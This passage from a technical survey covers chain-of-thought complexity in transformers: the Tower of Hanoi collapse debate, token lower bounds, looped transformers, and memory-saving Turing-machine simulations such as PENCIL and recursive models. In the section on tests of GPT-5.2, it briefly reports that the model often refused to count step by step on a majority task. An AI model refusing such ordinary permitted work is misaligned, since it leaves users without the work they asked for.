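The objection about output limits is right for the largest towers but doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. The programming test shows that the models know the algorithm, but not whether they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves, because the program leaves those moves to a computer, which overwrites its memory as it goes.

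In a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They also reported that the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that makes a wrong move this early hasn't run out of room to write. They also observed that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

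Later tests mostly indicate that output limits were a minor cause of the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Each answer could be short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and never ran out.

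Newer models also succeed on problems up to some size and fail beyond it. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on puzzles of increasing size. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. These results provide little evidence about the cause, since the experiment didn't vary context length separately from puzzle size.

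In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) varied how much of the record of earlier moves stayed in the context. They told four models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. The models then worked in one of three ways: they wrote the whole solution in one response, stopped when they chose to and restarted from the current position, or made a single move per request. A single move per request generally worked best, which suggests that a growing record of earlier moves hurts performance. GPT-5.2 was an exception and did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

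A short context didn't remove every error, however. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any given move, so a majority vote over several attempts could correct it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system that combined separate requests with voting completed more than a million moves of the puzzle without a mistake. But on large versions of Checkers Jumping, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, often because it left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones, and a majority vote couldn't correct those moves.

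## 2025 and 2026: how many reasoning tokens are unavoidable

The general minimum of about √τ tokens does not show that a chain of thought is needed for problems that a Turing machine can solve in n² steps or fewer. Parity, for example, takes only about n steps, so the bound would allow a decoder to compute it with no chain of thought. In practice, transformers have trouble learning parity on long inputs unless they write out intermediate steps. Two groups have since proved minimums for particular problems of this kind, each using a different simplified model of a transformer.

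### Attention that reads one position

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers in which every attention head reads only the position with the highest score. A fixed rule breaks ties, whereas the hard attention in the Turing machine simulations averages over them. The numbers of layers and heads can't grow with the input, but the vectors can have any width, the feed-forward networks can compute any function, and the weights can differ for each input length.

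The proof starts from Hahn's method of fixing a small share of the N input bits to draw attention away from the rest. Every vector the network computes over the input, not just its output, then depends on at most c of the bits left free, where c doesn't grow with N.

Amiri and colleagues then go through the chain of thought token by token. For each attention head at the position that produces the first token, they find the position that can reach the highest attention score under some setting of the free bits. That position's vector depends on at most c free bits, so fixing those bits to the values that give this score forces the head to read that position and determines what it retrieves. Doing this for H heads in each of L layers determines the first token and fixes at most cHL bits. Repeating the process for a chain of M tokens fixes at most cHLM bits.

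If the number of reasoning tokens M grows more slowly than the input length N, the whole chain, including the answer, can be fixed while most bits of a long input are still free to change. This can't happen if the chain computes parity correctly, because flipping any free bit changes the correct answer. M must therefore grow at least in proportion to N.

This result isn't obvious, because a single head can sometimes take account of the whole input. For example, it can check whether all the bits are 1 by searching for a 0 anywhere in the string, without a chain. Amiri and colleagues found that a regular language either lies in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a number of tokens at least proportional to N.

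The same method works for other problems in which fixing a small share of the input leaves the answer open. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

| Problem | Minimum number of tokens | Best known construction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N, by writing the parity of each longer prefix |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N, even for the middle digit alone | N log N for the whole product, using a Fourier transform |
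| Median of N numbers | N | N, by listing the lower half in order |
| Whether a path connects two of V vertices in a directed graph with E edges and no cycles | E log V | E log V, by breadth-first search |

In the last row, E log V is roughly the length of the input, since each edge is written as two vertex numbers in binary. For multiplication, the method taught in school would take about N² tokens.

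Much larger minimums would be very hard to prove. A decoder can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step, so a problem that required N² tokens would also require N² steps on a Turing machine. Amiri and colleagues note that such lower bounds on running time have been extremely hard to prove, even for NP-complete problems.

The proof establishes how the minimum number of reasoning tokens grows, but the minimum it guarantees is too small to be useful. Each layer multiplies c by more than 2^c. Even with one head and the smallest possible constants, c is 3 after one layer, 27 after two and about 3.6 billion after three. For a three-layer network, the proof therefore guarantees only about one token for every 11 billion input bits.

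Training experiments give a better idea of practical lengths. Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 bits, keeping only every k-th step of the chain. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. For the median, leaving out every second step caused some failures. On random graphs with 5 to 35 vertices, models with the full chain were perfect, while models without a chain beat chance only on the smallest graphs.

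The minimum for parity does not limit what softmax transformers can express, because Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity in one pass. Multiplication and the median are also in TC0, so circuit complexity gives no reason for them to need a chain. Amiri and colleagues argue that their bounds are relevant because of how transformers train. In all four problems, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped grows in proportion to the input length. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that a transformer can represent such functions only at weight settings where small changes cause large errors, and training rarely finds such settings on long inputs. It is still unknown whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn much shorter chains for any of these problems.

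### A limit on information per token

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, instead limited how much information a transformer can bring together to produce one token. Their model, the *bounded attention prefix oracle* (BAPO), divides the text at some point into a prefix and a suffix. The computation that produces the next token has access to the whole suffix, but gets only two things from the prefix:

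- a summary of a bits, which can't depend on the suffix
- up to b individual tokens, which attention selects using the suffix.

The summary represents the processing at earlier positions, which in a decoder can't use later tokens. The model must answer correctly wherever the text is divided, while a and b stay constant as the input grows. The summary, the selection and the final computation can be any functions, so the only limit is on the flow of information.

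A one-bit summary can hold the parity of the prefix, so parity is easy in this model. Majority is hard because the answer may depend on exactly how many 1s the prefix contains, and a constant number of bits can't record that for long inputs.

To see why, suppose that a = 1, and take three prefixes that are identical except for three bits, which are 111, 011 or 001. The shared part contains equally many 0s and 1s, placed so that attention always selects from it. A one-bit summary has two possible values, so at least two of the prefixes have the same summary. Suppose they are the ones with 111 and 011, and add the suffix 001 to both. Outside the shared part, the first string now has four 1s and two 0s, and the second has three of each. Only the first has a majority of 1s, but the model receives the same information about both and gives the same answer. Each of the other two pairs also has a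 suffix that leads to a mistake.

A short chain of thought doesn't help. If the model receives the same information about both strings, it writes the same first token for both, then the same second token, and so on. Each new token may change what attention selects, so the shared part needs more 0s and 1s for every token in the chain. If the chain grows more slowly than n, a long enough input has room for these extra 0s and 1s. Computing majority therefore requires a number of tokens at least proportional to n.

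In *triplet matching*, the input is a list of n numbers, and the question is whether any two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of m. The proof uses a + 1 possible last numbers, each with its own pair of earlier numbers that adds up to a multiple of m only with that last number. Each pair can be present or absent, so there are 2^(a+1) possible prefixes but only 2^a possible summaries. Two different prefixes must therefore share a summary. They differ in at least one pair, and when the input ends with that pair's last number, the answer is yes for one prefix and no for the other.

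For graph reachability, Tomlinson and colleagues use several long paths side by side. Swapping edges between the paths changes which starting point leads to which end. There are more ways to swap the edges than there are summaries, so the model again gives the same answer for two graphs that have different correct answers.

| Problem | Minimum number of tokens | Best known construction |
|---|---|---|
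| Majority of n bits | n | n log n, by keeping a count in binary |
| Triplet matching with n numbers | n | n, by reducing the problem to a series of searches for pairs |
| Reachability with n vertices and m edges | m | n², by searching the graph |

The upper and lower bounds for reachability match when the graph has about n² edges. The constructions use a stricter version of the model, because the original has a loophole. If a decoder first copies out the input, every division of the text leaves a complete copy on at least one side. Since each side can compute any function, the decoder can then solve any problem, even an undecidable one, with n + 1 tokens. In the stricter version, the model must be able to compute its own summaries under the same limits. The lower bounds apply to both versions.

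Some problems that are hard in this model need only a short chain. For example, if the input is a list of n pointers and the task is to follow k of them in succession, k tokens are enough, and k can be as small as log n.

Parity needs n reasoning tokens in the model with one-position attention but none in BAPO. BAPO underestimates transformers' ability to express majority, which averaging attention with logarithmic precision can solve in a single pass. In BAPO, a summary of about log n bits would be enough for majority. The minimum number of tokens therefore depends on a constant limit on information, which is a hypothesis about trained models, not a mathematical fact about transformers. Adding layers doesn't change the bound if this limit stays the same, but it might let more information through.

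### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three problems at six sizes, from n = 5 to n = 101. Each model received 500 instances at every size, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to n. Gemini used many more tokens, 8,000 to 9,000 for majority and triplet matching at n = 101, and its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. On three problems that are easy in BAPO, both models used far fewer tokens, and the number often levelled off as the problems grew.

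Tomlinson and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to write its steps in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, accuracy on triplet matching and reachability improved but still fell on larger problems. With 200 words it was nearly perfect even at n = 101, so the model's internal reasoning was longer than necessary. The results on the majority task are less informative, because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or gave a wrong total without working through the steps.

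The failures under a fixed word limit are consistent with a minimum number of reasoning tokens that grows with n. But values of n up to 101 are too small to distinguish linear growth from n log n growth. The number of tokens a model writes also doesn't establish how many are necessary.

### Looped transformers

These minimums count tokens, but a transformer can also take serial steps without writing tokens. A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times before it produces any output. Each repetition updates the vectors at all positions, so intermediate results stay in the vectors and the context doesn't grow. Researchers call this *latent thought*. The number of repetitions can depend on the length of the input, although the weights stay the same.

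Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can recognise any regular language by repeating a block of layers about log n times on an input of n symbols. Each symbol acts as a function from an automaton's current state to its next state. The network combines these functions for neighbouring pairs of symbols, then for groups of four, and so on, until one function covers the whole string. To track five objects through 1,024 rearrangements, it needs 10 repetitions of an eight-layer block, followed by nine more layers. The earlier chain-of-thought construction writes 1,025 tokens for the same task. If TC0 ≠ NC1, logarithmically many tokens wouldn't be enough, because transformers with such short chains can only solve problems in TC0.

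The result also gives limits for ordinary transformers, whose depth is fixed. If each layer can have its own weights, 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, a network with 32 layers can handle strings of 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

For graph connectivity, each repetition doubles the length of the paths that the network can find. To determine whether a path leads from i to j, the network checks whether shorter paths lead from i to some vertex k and from k to j. Ten repetitions are enough for about 1,000 vertices. However, the construction lengthens the context by adding a blank input token for every possible triple of i, k and j, or about a billion tokens for a graph of this size. The network can process these blanks in parallel.

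Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction about depth by training ordinary transformers, without loops, to track rearrangements of five objects. They used 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 steps and measured the longest sequences each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling this length took about five more layers, close to the four in the formula. Doubling the width of the vectors added only about seven steps. These figures come from the best training run for each depth and width, so they may not reflect a typical run.

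Blank tokens add power even without loops. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with averaging attention and polynomially many blanks can solve in one pass exactly the problems in TC0, which include parity, multiplication and the median. No polynomial number of blanks is enough for parity with the one-position attention of Amiri and colleagues. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the results for padded transformers hold for several types of attention, as long as each position has enough memory to store a position number.

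Adding loops extends this to deeper circuits. With polynomially many blanks and about (log n)^k loops, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, which are those solvable by polynomial-size circuits with majority gates and depth proportional to (log n)^k. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

### Comparing loops with tokens

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compared the two methods by representing a computation as a graph with one node per operation. A chain of thought can evaluate the graph with a number of tokens proportional to its *size*, the total number of nodes. A looped transformer can evaluate all the operations at one level together, so the number of repetitions depends on the graph's *depth*, the length of the longest sequence of operations that must run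 in order. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only 10 levels.

For decision problems, a looped network with (log n)^k repetitions can solve every problem in TC^k, while a chain of thought with (log n)^k tokens can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). The token limit holds because a shallow circuit can do the work of any log n consecutive tokens, which leaves only (log n)^(k−1) blocks to process in order. If the two classes differ, the looped network can solve some problems that the chain of thought can't. However, the looped network must be wide enough to hold many results at once, and its width can grow with the input.

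Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The table gives the accuracy of looped models with 4 and 8 repetitions and of chain-of-thought models with 32 and 64 tokens:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine a sequence of rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Determine whether a path connects two vertices | 95.8% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
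| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 99.4% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Compute the edit distance | 72.9% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

Looped models generally needed far fewer steps, but the 64-token chains were the most accurate on path finding and edit distance.

Each repetition of a loop also takes more computation than generating a token, because it updates every position, while a decoder that stores its keys and values processes only the new one. For 1,024 rearrangements, ten repetitions update 10,240 positions, about ten times as many as a chain of 1,025 tokens. Xu and Sato argue that counting steps is still a fair way to compare waiting times, since generating one token at a time leaves much of a modern processor idle.

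### Where chains of thought keep an advantage

Loops save the most time on problems that divide into parallel parts. A chain of thought with polynomially many tokens can solve P-complete problems, such as evaluating a given circuit, but a looped transformer cannot solve them in (log n)^k repetitions for any constant k unless NC = P. It can solve them with polynomially many repetitions. Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that a looped transformer can imitate a chain of thought step by step, but it then needs extra positions to hold the tokens the chain would have written.

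This need for storage is the subject of *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang considered loops that can reread the input but carry only s vectors from one repetition to the next, each with d numbers of p bits. A Turing machine can simulate T repetitions in space proportional to

s · d · p + log n + log T

A program simulating the loop stores the vectors, rereads the input whenever attention needs it, and counts the repetitions. Running the loop longer therefore adds almost no memory, whereas a chain of thought gains memory with every token it writes. If s · d · p and log T are each at most a power of log n, the loop can't solve P-complete problems, assuming that some problems in P need more space than any power of log n. Standard looped transformers escape this limit because they carry a vector for every position in the input.

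A chain-of-thought model that picks its tokens at random can estimate how many assignments satisfy certain logical formulas by drawing random samples, while the loops that Xu and Sato studied make no random choices between output tokens. Xu and Sato proved that polynomially long chains can therefore approximate some quantities that polynomially many loops can't, assuming that some counting problems have efficient randomized approximation methods but no efficient deterministic ones. This assumption is doubtful, because many complexity theorists expect randomness to add no essential power to polynomial-time algorithms. The proof of L = BPL in the *OpenAI Math Collection* already shows this for machines with logarithmic space. A looped model that received random bits with its input would also avoid the limitation.

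Looped models have begun to scale to general-purpose language modelling, according to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026). A model can also combine loops with tokens. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) constructed a Turing machine simulation that runs L steps inside the network for each token it writes. This divides both the number of tokens and the necessary context window by L, compared with the same simulation without loops. They suspect that such a model would be hard to train for large L, because the text would contain only every L-th step and next-token prediction would give no direct feedback on the others. The construction also assumes that the input is already in the key-value cache, arranged in a particular way. The total memory doesn't shrink, because each repetition of the loop keeps its own cache and the caches together still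 hold the machine's whole tape.

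## 2025 and 2026: simulations whose context grows with memory instead of time

A Turing machine needs only its latest configuration to continue, so a decoder that simulates one could delete most of what it has written. In 2025 Yang and colleagues proved that a single deletion rule is enough for this. Their scheme, PENCIL, combines an ordinary decoder with a small program that checks the context after every new token and shortens it whenever it matches a certain pattern. With C for the earlier text, W for working and A for an answer, the rule is

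C · *call* · W · *separator* · A · *return* → C · A

The words in italics stand for three special tokens, which the decoder generates like any others. When the decoder generates a return, the program finds the nearest separator before it, then the nearest call before that separator. The program deletes the three special tokens and the working between the call and the separator, so the answer directly follows the earlier text.

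C may contain calls that have not returned yet, so calls can be nested, like functions that call other functions. Suppose the decoder has to determine whether there is an x such that "x or y" is true for every y. It starts with x = 0:

| Latest event | Text in the context |
|---|---|
| The decoder tests x = 0 with y = 0 | question; open call for x = 0; open call for y = 0; working |
| The inner call returns | question; open call for x = 0; "false for y = 0" |
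| The outer call returns | question; "x = 0 fails" |
| The decoder tests x = 1 with y = 0 | question; "x = 0 fails"; open call for x = 1; open call for y = 0; working |

With N variables, such a search may go through 2^N combinations of values, but at most N calls are open at any time.

The main theorem extends this saving to all Turing machines. For every machine, there is a decoder of fixed size that produces the same output on every input. If the machine takes T steps and uses S cells, the decoder generates at most a constant times T tokens, and its context never holds more than a constant times S tokens. The proof assumes hard attention and a positional encoding that contains the position as a number.

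### When to write a summary

A Turing machine's run doesn't usually divide into calls with short answers. The proof therefore uses a special case of the rule, in which the answer is itself a new call:

C · *call* · W · *separator* · *call* · W′ · *return* → C · *call* · W′

This replaces W with W′. The decoder writes one token for each step of the machine, as in append-only decoding. From time to time it also writes out the machine's whole configuration as W′, and the program deletes everything W′ replaces. To fill in each cell of W′, the decoder can find the latest write to that cell with the same attention search it uses to simulate a step.

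If the decoder writes one of these summaries after every step, it copies the whole tape each time and generates about T · S tokens, but if it waits too long, the records of individual steps fill the context. Yang and colleagues' decoder writes a summary as soon as the configuration would take up less than half as many tokens as the current text.

This keeps the context to at most about 3S tokens. Until the decoder starts a summary, the text is at most twice as long as the configuration, or about 2S tokens. The summary adds at most S more.

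It also keeps the total number of tokens low. Let ℓᵢ be the length of the i-th summary and kᵢ the number of steps that the decoder simulated since the previous one. The text before the summary then has ℓᵢ₋₁ + kᵢ tokens, and the rule guarantees that

ℓᵢ < (ℓᵢ₋₁ + kᵢ)/2

Let L be the combined length of all the summaries, and ℓ₀ the length of the starting text. Adding up the inequalities gives L < (ℓ₀ + L + T)/2, and therefore

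L < T + ℓ₀

The decoder therefore uses fewer tokens for summaries than for the input and the simulated steps combined. At least one step separates any two summaries, so the decoder needs only a constant number of special tokens per step.

The power-of-two machine from the first section takes 21,505 steps on 1,024 ones and uses 1,025 cells. If each configuration takes 1,025 tokens, and leaving out the special tokens, the schedules compare as follows:

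| Summary written | Tokens generated | Longest context |
|---|---|---|
| after every step | 22 million | 2,051 |
| by Yang and colleagues' rule, about every 1,026 steps | 42,005 | 3,076 |
| every 10,000 steps | 23,555 | 12,050 |
| never | 21,505 | 22,529 |

The rule nearly doubles the number of tokens but reduces attention computation, because each token attends to a shorter text. Over this run, an attention head processes roughly 100 million pairs of tokens, compared with 254 million in append-only decoding. The lower figure includes recomputing each summary's keys and values, which is necessary because the model first computed them while the deleted text still preceded the summary.

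The proof works for any process that generates tokens one at a time and has suitable summaries, not just for Turing machines. A summary must lead to the same next token as the full text. If two texts have the same summary, their summaries must still match after the same tokens are added to both.

Brösamle and Eckstein proved a similar theorem in 2026 for what they call *summarised chain of thought*, in which the model writes its reasoning in segments. Each segment ends with a summary or the final answer, and the next segment starts with only that summary. No segment is longer than a constant times S, and the total length of all segments is proportional to T + n.

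Their decoder decides when to summarize based on the length of the text at the start of the segment. If a segment starts with b tokens, the decoder simulates b steps before summarizing. The tape can grow by at most one cell per step, so the new summary has at most about 2b tokens, or two per simulated step. Since b is at most about S, the segment's length stays within a constant times S.

This theorem covers machines with several tapes, not only the one-tape machines in PENCIL's proof. As in the construction without summaries, softmax attention and low precision are enough, but the network's depth and width now grow with the logarithm of the space S instead of the logarithm of the running time T. For a binary counter with 100 digits, which takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, log₂ T is at least 100, while log₂ S is only about 7.

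### What a polynomial context can reach

In append-only decoding, a context of polynomial length allows only polynomially many tokens, so the decoder can't solve any problem outside P. Yang and colleagues point out that this also holds for other models that generate each token in polynomial time, such as state-space models, a relative of recurrent networks.

PENCIL can generate exponentially many tokens while keeping only polynomially many in its context. Since a machine with polynomial space can run for exponentially many steps, this lets PENCIL solve every problem in PSPACE. It can solve no others with a polynomial context, because a Turing machine can simulate it in polynomial space by storing only the current context and erasing its other work after each token.

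If P ≠ PSPACE, PENCIL can therefore solve more problems with a polynomial context than append-only decoding can. In practice, no model can generate 2¹⁰⁰ tokens, however short its context, so the savings are useful for runs that a model could finish but whose full record would not fit in its context.

Yang and colleagues also cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that append-only decoding needs exponentially many tokens even for satisfiability. That argument no longer works, because OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the faster algorithms from logical formulas to nondeterministic machines in general. The weaker claim that append-only decoding needs more than polynomially many tokens for satisfiability still holds if P ≠ NP.

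### A window that works as a queue

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, reached the same memory bound without a program that deletes text. Their transformer reads only the last s tokens, so it copies every symbol again before that symbol leaves the window.

Their proof uses a *Post machine*, a device that Emil Post described in 1936. It keeps its data in a queue, and at each step removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. A full context window works the same way, because each new token displaces the oldest one.

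Each token contains a tape symbol and a state. The window holds the tape's cells in order, starting with the cell under the tape head and wrapping round from the last cell to the first. An attention head reads the symbol from the oldest token in the window, and the newest token supplies the state. A feed-forward network then looks up the next token.

Suppose the tape contains a, b, c and d, and the tape head is on b:

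| Step of the Turing machine | Window afterwards, oldest token first | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| start | b c d a | |
| replace b with x and move right | c d a x | 1 |
| replace c with y and move left | x y d a | 3 |

A move to the right takes one token. A move to the left takes S − 1 tokens, or three on this tape, because the decoder has to bring the previous cell, which now holds x, to the front of the queue. It does this by appending y and then copying d and a. To know when to stop, it can mark y and look for the symbol just ahead of the mark.

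The total can therefore reach about T · S tokens. On an input of 1,024 ones, the power-of-two machine moves left about 10,240 times, so this method takes about 10.5 million tokens, compared with 42,000 under PENCIL's schedule.

Li and Wang define WINDOW(s(n)) as the set of problems that a transformer can solve with a window proportional to s(n), if its parameters and their precision stay fixed and it may generate any number of tokens. They proved that

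WINDOW(s(n)) = SPACE(s(n)) for s(n) ≥ n

With the queue, the window can decide every problem in SPACE(s(n)). Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens, computing the next one, adding it to the store and dropping the oldest. Merrill and Sabharwal used nearly the same machine for their space bound on append-only decoding, but its store had to grow with every token. The condition s(n) ≥ n is necessary because the window has to hold the input at the start.

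The attention head depends on the distance back to the oldest token, which changes with the window's length. Li and Wang therefore adjust the positional encoding by an explicit formula when the window gets longer, and they don't count the encoding among the model's parameters.

### Fewer tokens per step

Later in 2025, Li and Wang's *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* reduced the number of tokens per simulated step from about S to about S^c, where c can be any number above zero. The window remains proportional to S.

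Their new construction splits the tape at the tape head into two stacks, one for the cells on each side. When the head moves, a symbol moves from one stack to the other. Each stack is spread over queues of increasing size, and its top is always in the smallest queue. The decoder goes through the smallest queue at every step, but moves symbols to or from a larger queue only when a smaller one is full or empty.

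For a tape of a million cells and three levels of queues, the costs are roughly as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Size of the queue | Tokens each time the decoder uses it | How often | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | every step | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | at most once in 100 steps | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | at most once in 10,000 steps | 100 |

A step therefore takes a few hundred tokens on average, up to a constant factor, instead of about a million. The simulation rarely uses the larger queues because every transfer leaves the smaller ones half full, so it can add or remove many symbols before the next transfer.

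Each level needs three queues per stack, two for the symbols and one as a buffer. Three levels for both stacks of one tape make 18 queues. An attention head can read only one queue, so the network needs 18 heads, counted over all its layers. With k tapes and K heads in total, the number of tokens per step is proportional to

S^(6k/K)

A smaller exponent therefore requires a larger network, but the network's size doesn't depend on the input. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 4,096 query heads across all its layers. With two tapes, that would be enough for 341 levels of queues, so each level could be twice as large as the one before on tapes of up to 2³⁴¹ cells. The average overhead per step would then grow only with log S.

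In this construction, every attention head reads a single token at a fixed distance, so the attention work per token stays constant as the window grows. The total attention work is proportional to T · S^c, compared with T · S for PENCIL with full attention.

Li and Wang leave open whether a transformer with fixed size and precision can run the simulation with a constant number of tokens per step. Their positional encoding also requires knowing the space bound in advance, while PENCIL doesn't need the bound because its decoder measures the configuration as it runs.

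### Contexts that open other contexts

PENCIL and the sliding window both keep the computation in a single context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that no such method can solve problems outside SPACE(S) with a context of length S, however it edits the text. This is again because a Turing machine can imitate the model by storing the current context, provided that generating and editing the text takes at most about S cells. Summarising is therefore the best possible strategy for a single context.

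They then let the model open further contexts. A call pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a question. A return closes the new context and adds its answer to the paused one. A nested call in PENCIL can still read everything before it, whereas a call in a *recursive model* can read only its own question and, in some variants, the original problem.

This allows any computation that takes T steps to run in contexts of only n + O(log T) tokens, where O(log T) means at most a constant times log T. To find what a cell contains after a given step, including the machine's state if the tape head is there, the model only needs to know what that cell and its two neighbours contained one step earlier, because the tape head moves at most one cell per step. The model can open a new context for each of these three cells and continue in this way until it reaches the input. Each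 context holds only the input, a step number, a cell number and up to three short answers.

This simulation repeats a huge number of questions. Finding the contents of one cell can take 3,280 questions in a seven-step run and more than 10¹⁹ in a 40-step run. The model could avoid the repetition by storing every answer, but there are about T · S different questions, so the stored answers could take up far more room than an append-only record.

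The paused contexts take up memory even when no answers are stored. In this example, up to T + 1 contexts are open at once, and each needs about log T symbols for its question, for a total of about T log T. Yang, Srebro and Li distinguish *local space*, the length of the longest context, from *global space*, the total length of all open contexts. They focus on local space because attention reads only the active context, while the others can stay in cheaper storage. Under their theorem, the model therefore has to read less at once, but the total memory can increase.

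If the stack's depth is limited to a constant, the recursive model can again solve exactly the problems in SPACE(S), and it needs a number of tokens proportional to T, as PENCIL does. More generally, a stack of D contexts of at most S tokens each holds at most D · S tokens. A Turing machine can simulate it in about that much space, so the extra power comes from the memory in the stack.

With contexts of polynomial length and no limit on depth, recursive models can solve everything in *EXPTIME*, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem shows that EXPTIME is larger than P, so the advantage of recursive models over append-only decoding with a polynomial context doesn't depend on a conjecture. Yang, Srebro and Li also considered systems that combine several models, tools and control programs. With the same limit on the length of each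 context, these systems can't solve more problems than recursive models can, as long as the tools stay within similar time and space limits.

A model that works in short contexts still has to read the input. If the answer is somewhere in a long document, recursion helps only if the model can bring the relevant passage into a context.

### The constructions compared

The following table leaves out constant factors:

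| Construction | Longest context | Tokens generated | Bits per number | Depth and width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues; Merrill and Sabharwal | n + T | T | log T | constant |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | n + T | T | unlimited | constant |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | T log T | T log T | constant | width grows with log T |
| Qiu and colleagues | T log T | T log T | log T | constant |
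| Brösamle and Eckstein, without summaries | T | T | log log T | both grow with log T |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | S | T | log log S | both grow with log S |
| PENCIL | S | T | log S | constant |
| Li and Wang, one queue | S | T · S | constant | constant |
| Li and Wang, several queues | S | T · S^c | constant | constant |
| Recursive model, constant depth of stack | S | T | log S | constant |
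| Recursive model, unlimited depth of stack | n + log T | up to exponential in T | log of the context length | constant |

Li and Wang list log T bits for PENCIL, while Brösamle and Eckstein list log S. Log S seems right, since positions in PENCIL's context never exceed a constant times S.

No construction in the table combines a context of S with T tokens and constant precision and size, though PENCIL's precision grows only slowly.

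### Running with less memory than the original machine

A context proportional to S saves little if the machine uses a new cell at nearly every step, because S is then almost as large as T. But another machine may be able to solve the same problem with less memory. If the original is a multitape machine that takes t steps, Williams's theorem guarantees one that uses only about √(t log t) cells. Together with Li and Wang's equality, this gives

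TIME(t) ⊆ SPACE(√(t log t)) = WINDOW(√(t log t))

as long as √(t log t) is at least n. For a computation of a billion steps, a window of about 170,000 tokens is therefore enough, leaving constants aside. The same bound applies to PENCIL's context.

The bound gives no useful limit on the number of tokens. Williams saves memory by recomputing blocks of steps, and which blocks the new machine must recompute depends on how the original machine's tape heads moved. The new machine has no room to record these movements in full detail. Instead, it guesses whether each tape's head ends each block one section of tape to the left, one section to the right, or in the same section, and it tries every combination of guesses. If a guess is wrong, the simulation of that block produces a failure signal, which passes through all later calculations to the final result, and the machine tries the next combination.

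A billion steps make about 5,800 blocks of 170,000 steps each. A single tape then has 3^5,800 combinations of guesses, a number with more than 2,700 digits. A decoder using this method would keep its context within the window but would never finish. If it instead used PENCIL to simulate the original machine, it would need only a few billion tokens, but its context might have to hold a billion cells.

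The constants are also unknown in practice. They depend on the machine and on both simulations, and neither proof is designed to keep them small. The theorem doesn't cover all programs for ordinary computers, which can jump to any memory address. Williams notes that with such jumps, one block could depend on so many earlier blocks that recording the dependencies would take too much space. The theorem does extend to programs whose sequence of memory addresses is easy to compute in advance.

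The theorem also implies that, for every ε > 0, some problems solvable in s cells take more than s^(2−ε) steps on any multitape machine. Li and Wang point out that such problems need a window of only s tokens. This falls just short of proving that append-only decoding sometimes needs a longer context than a sliding window, because by Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound, an append-only decoder with s tokens might still solve problems that take about s² steps. If someone improved Williams's bound from √(t log t) to t^0.49, some problems solvable in s cells would take more than s^2.04 steps, and an append-only decoder would need more than about s^1.02 tokens for them.

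### Improvements since Williams's theorem

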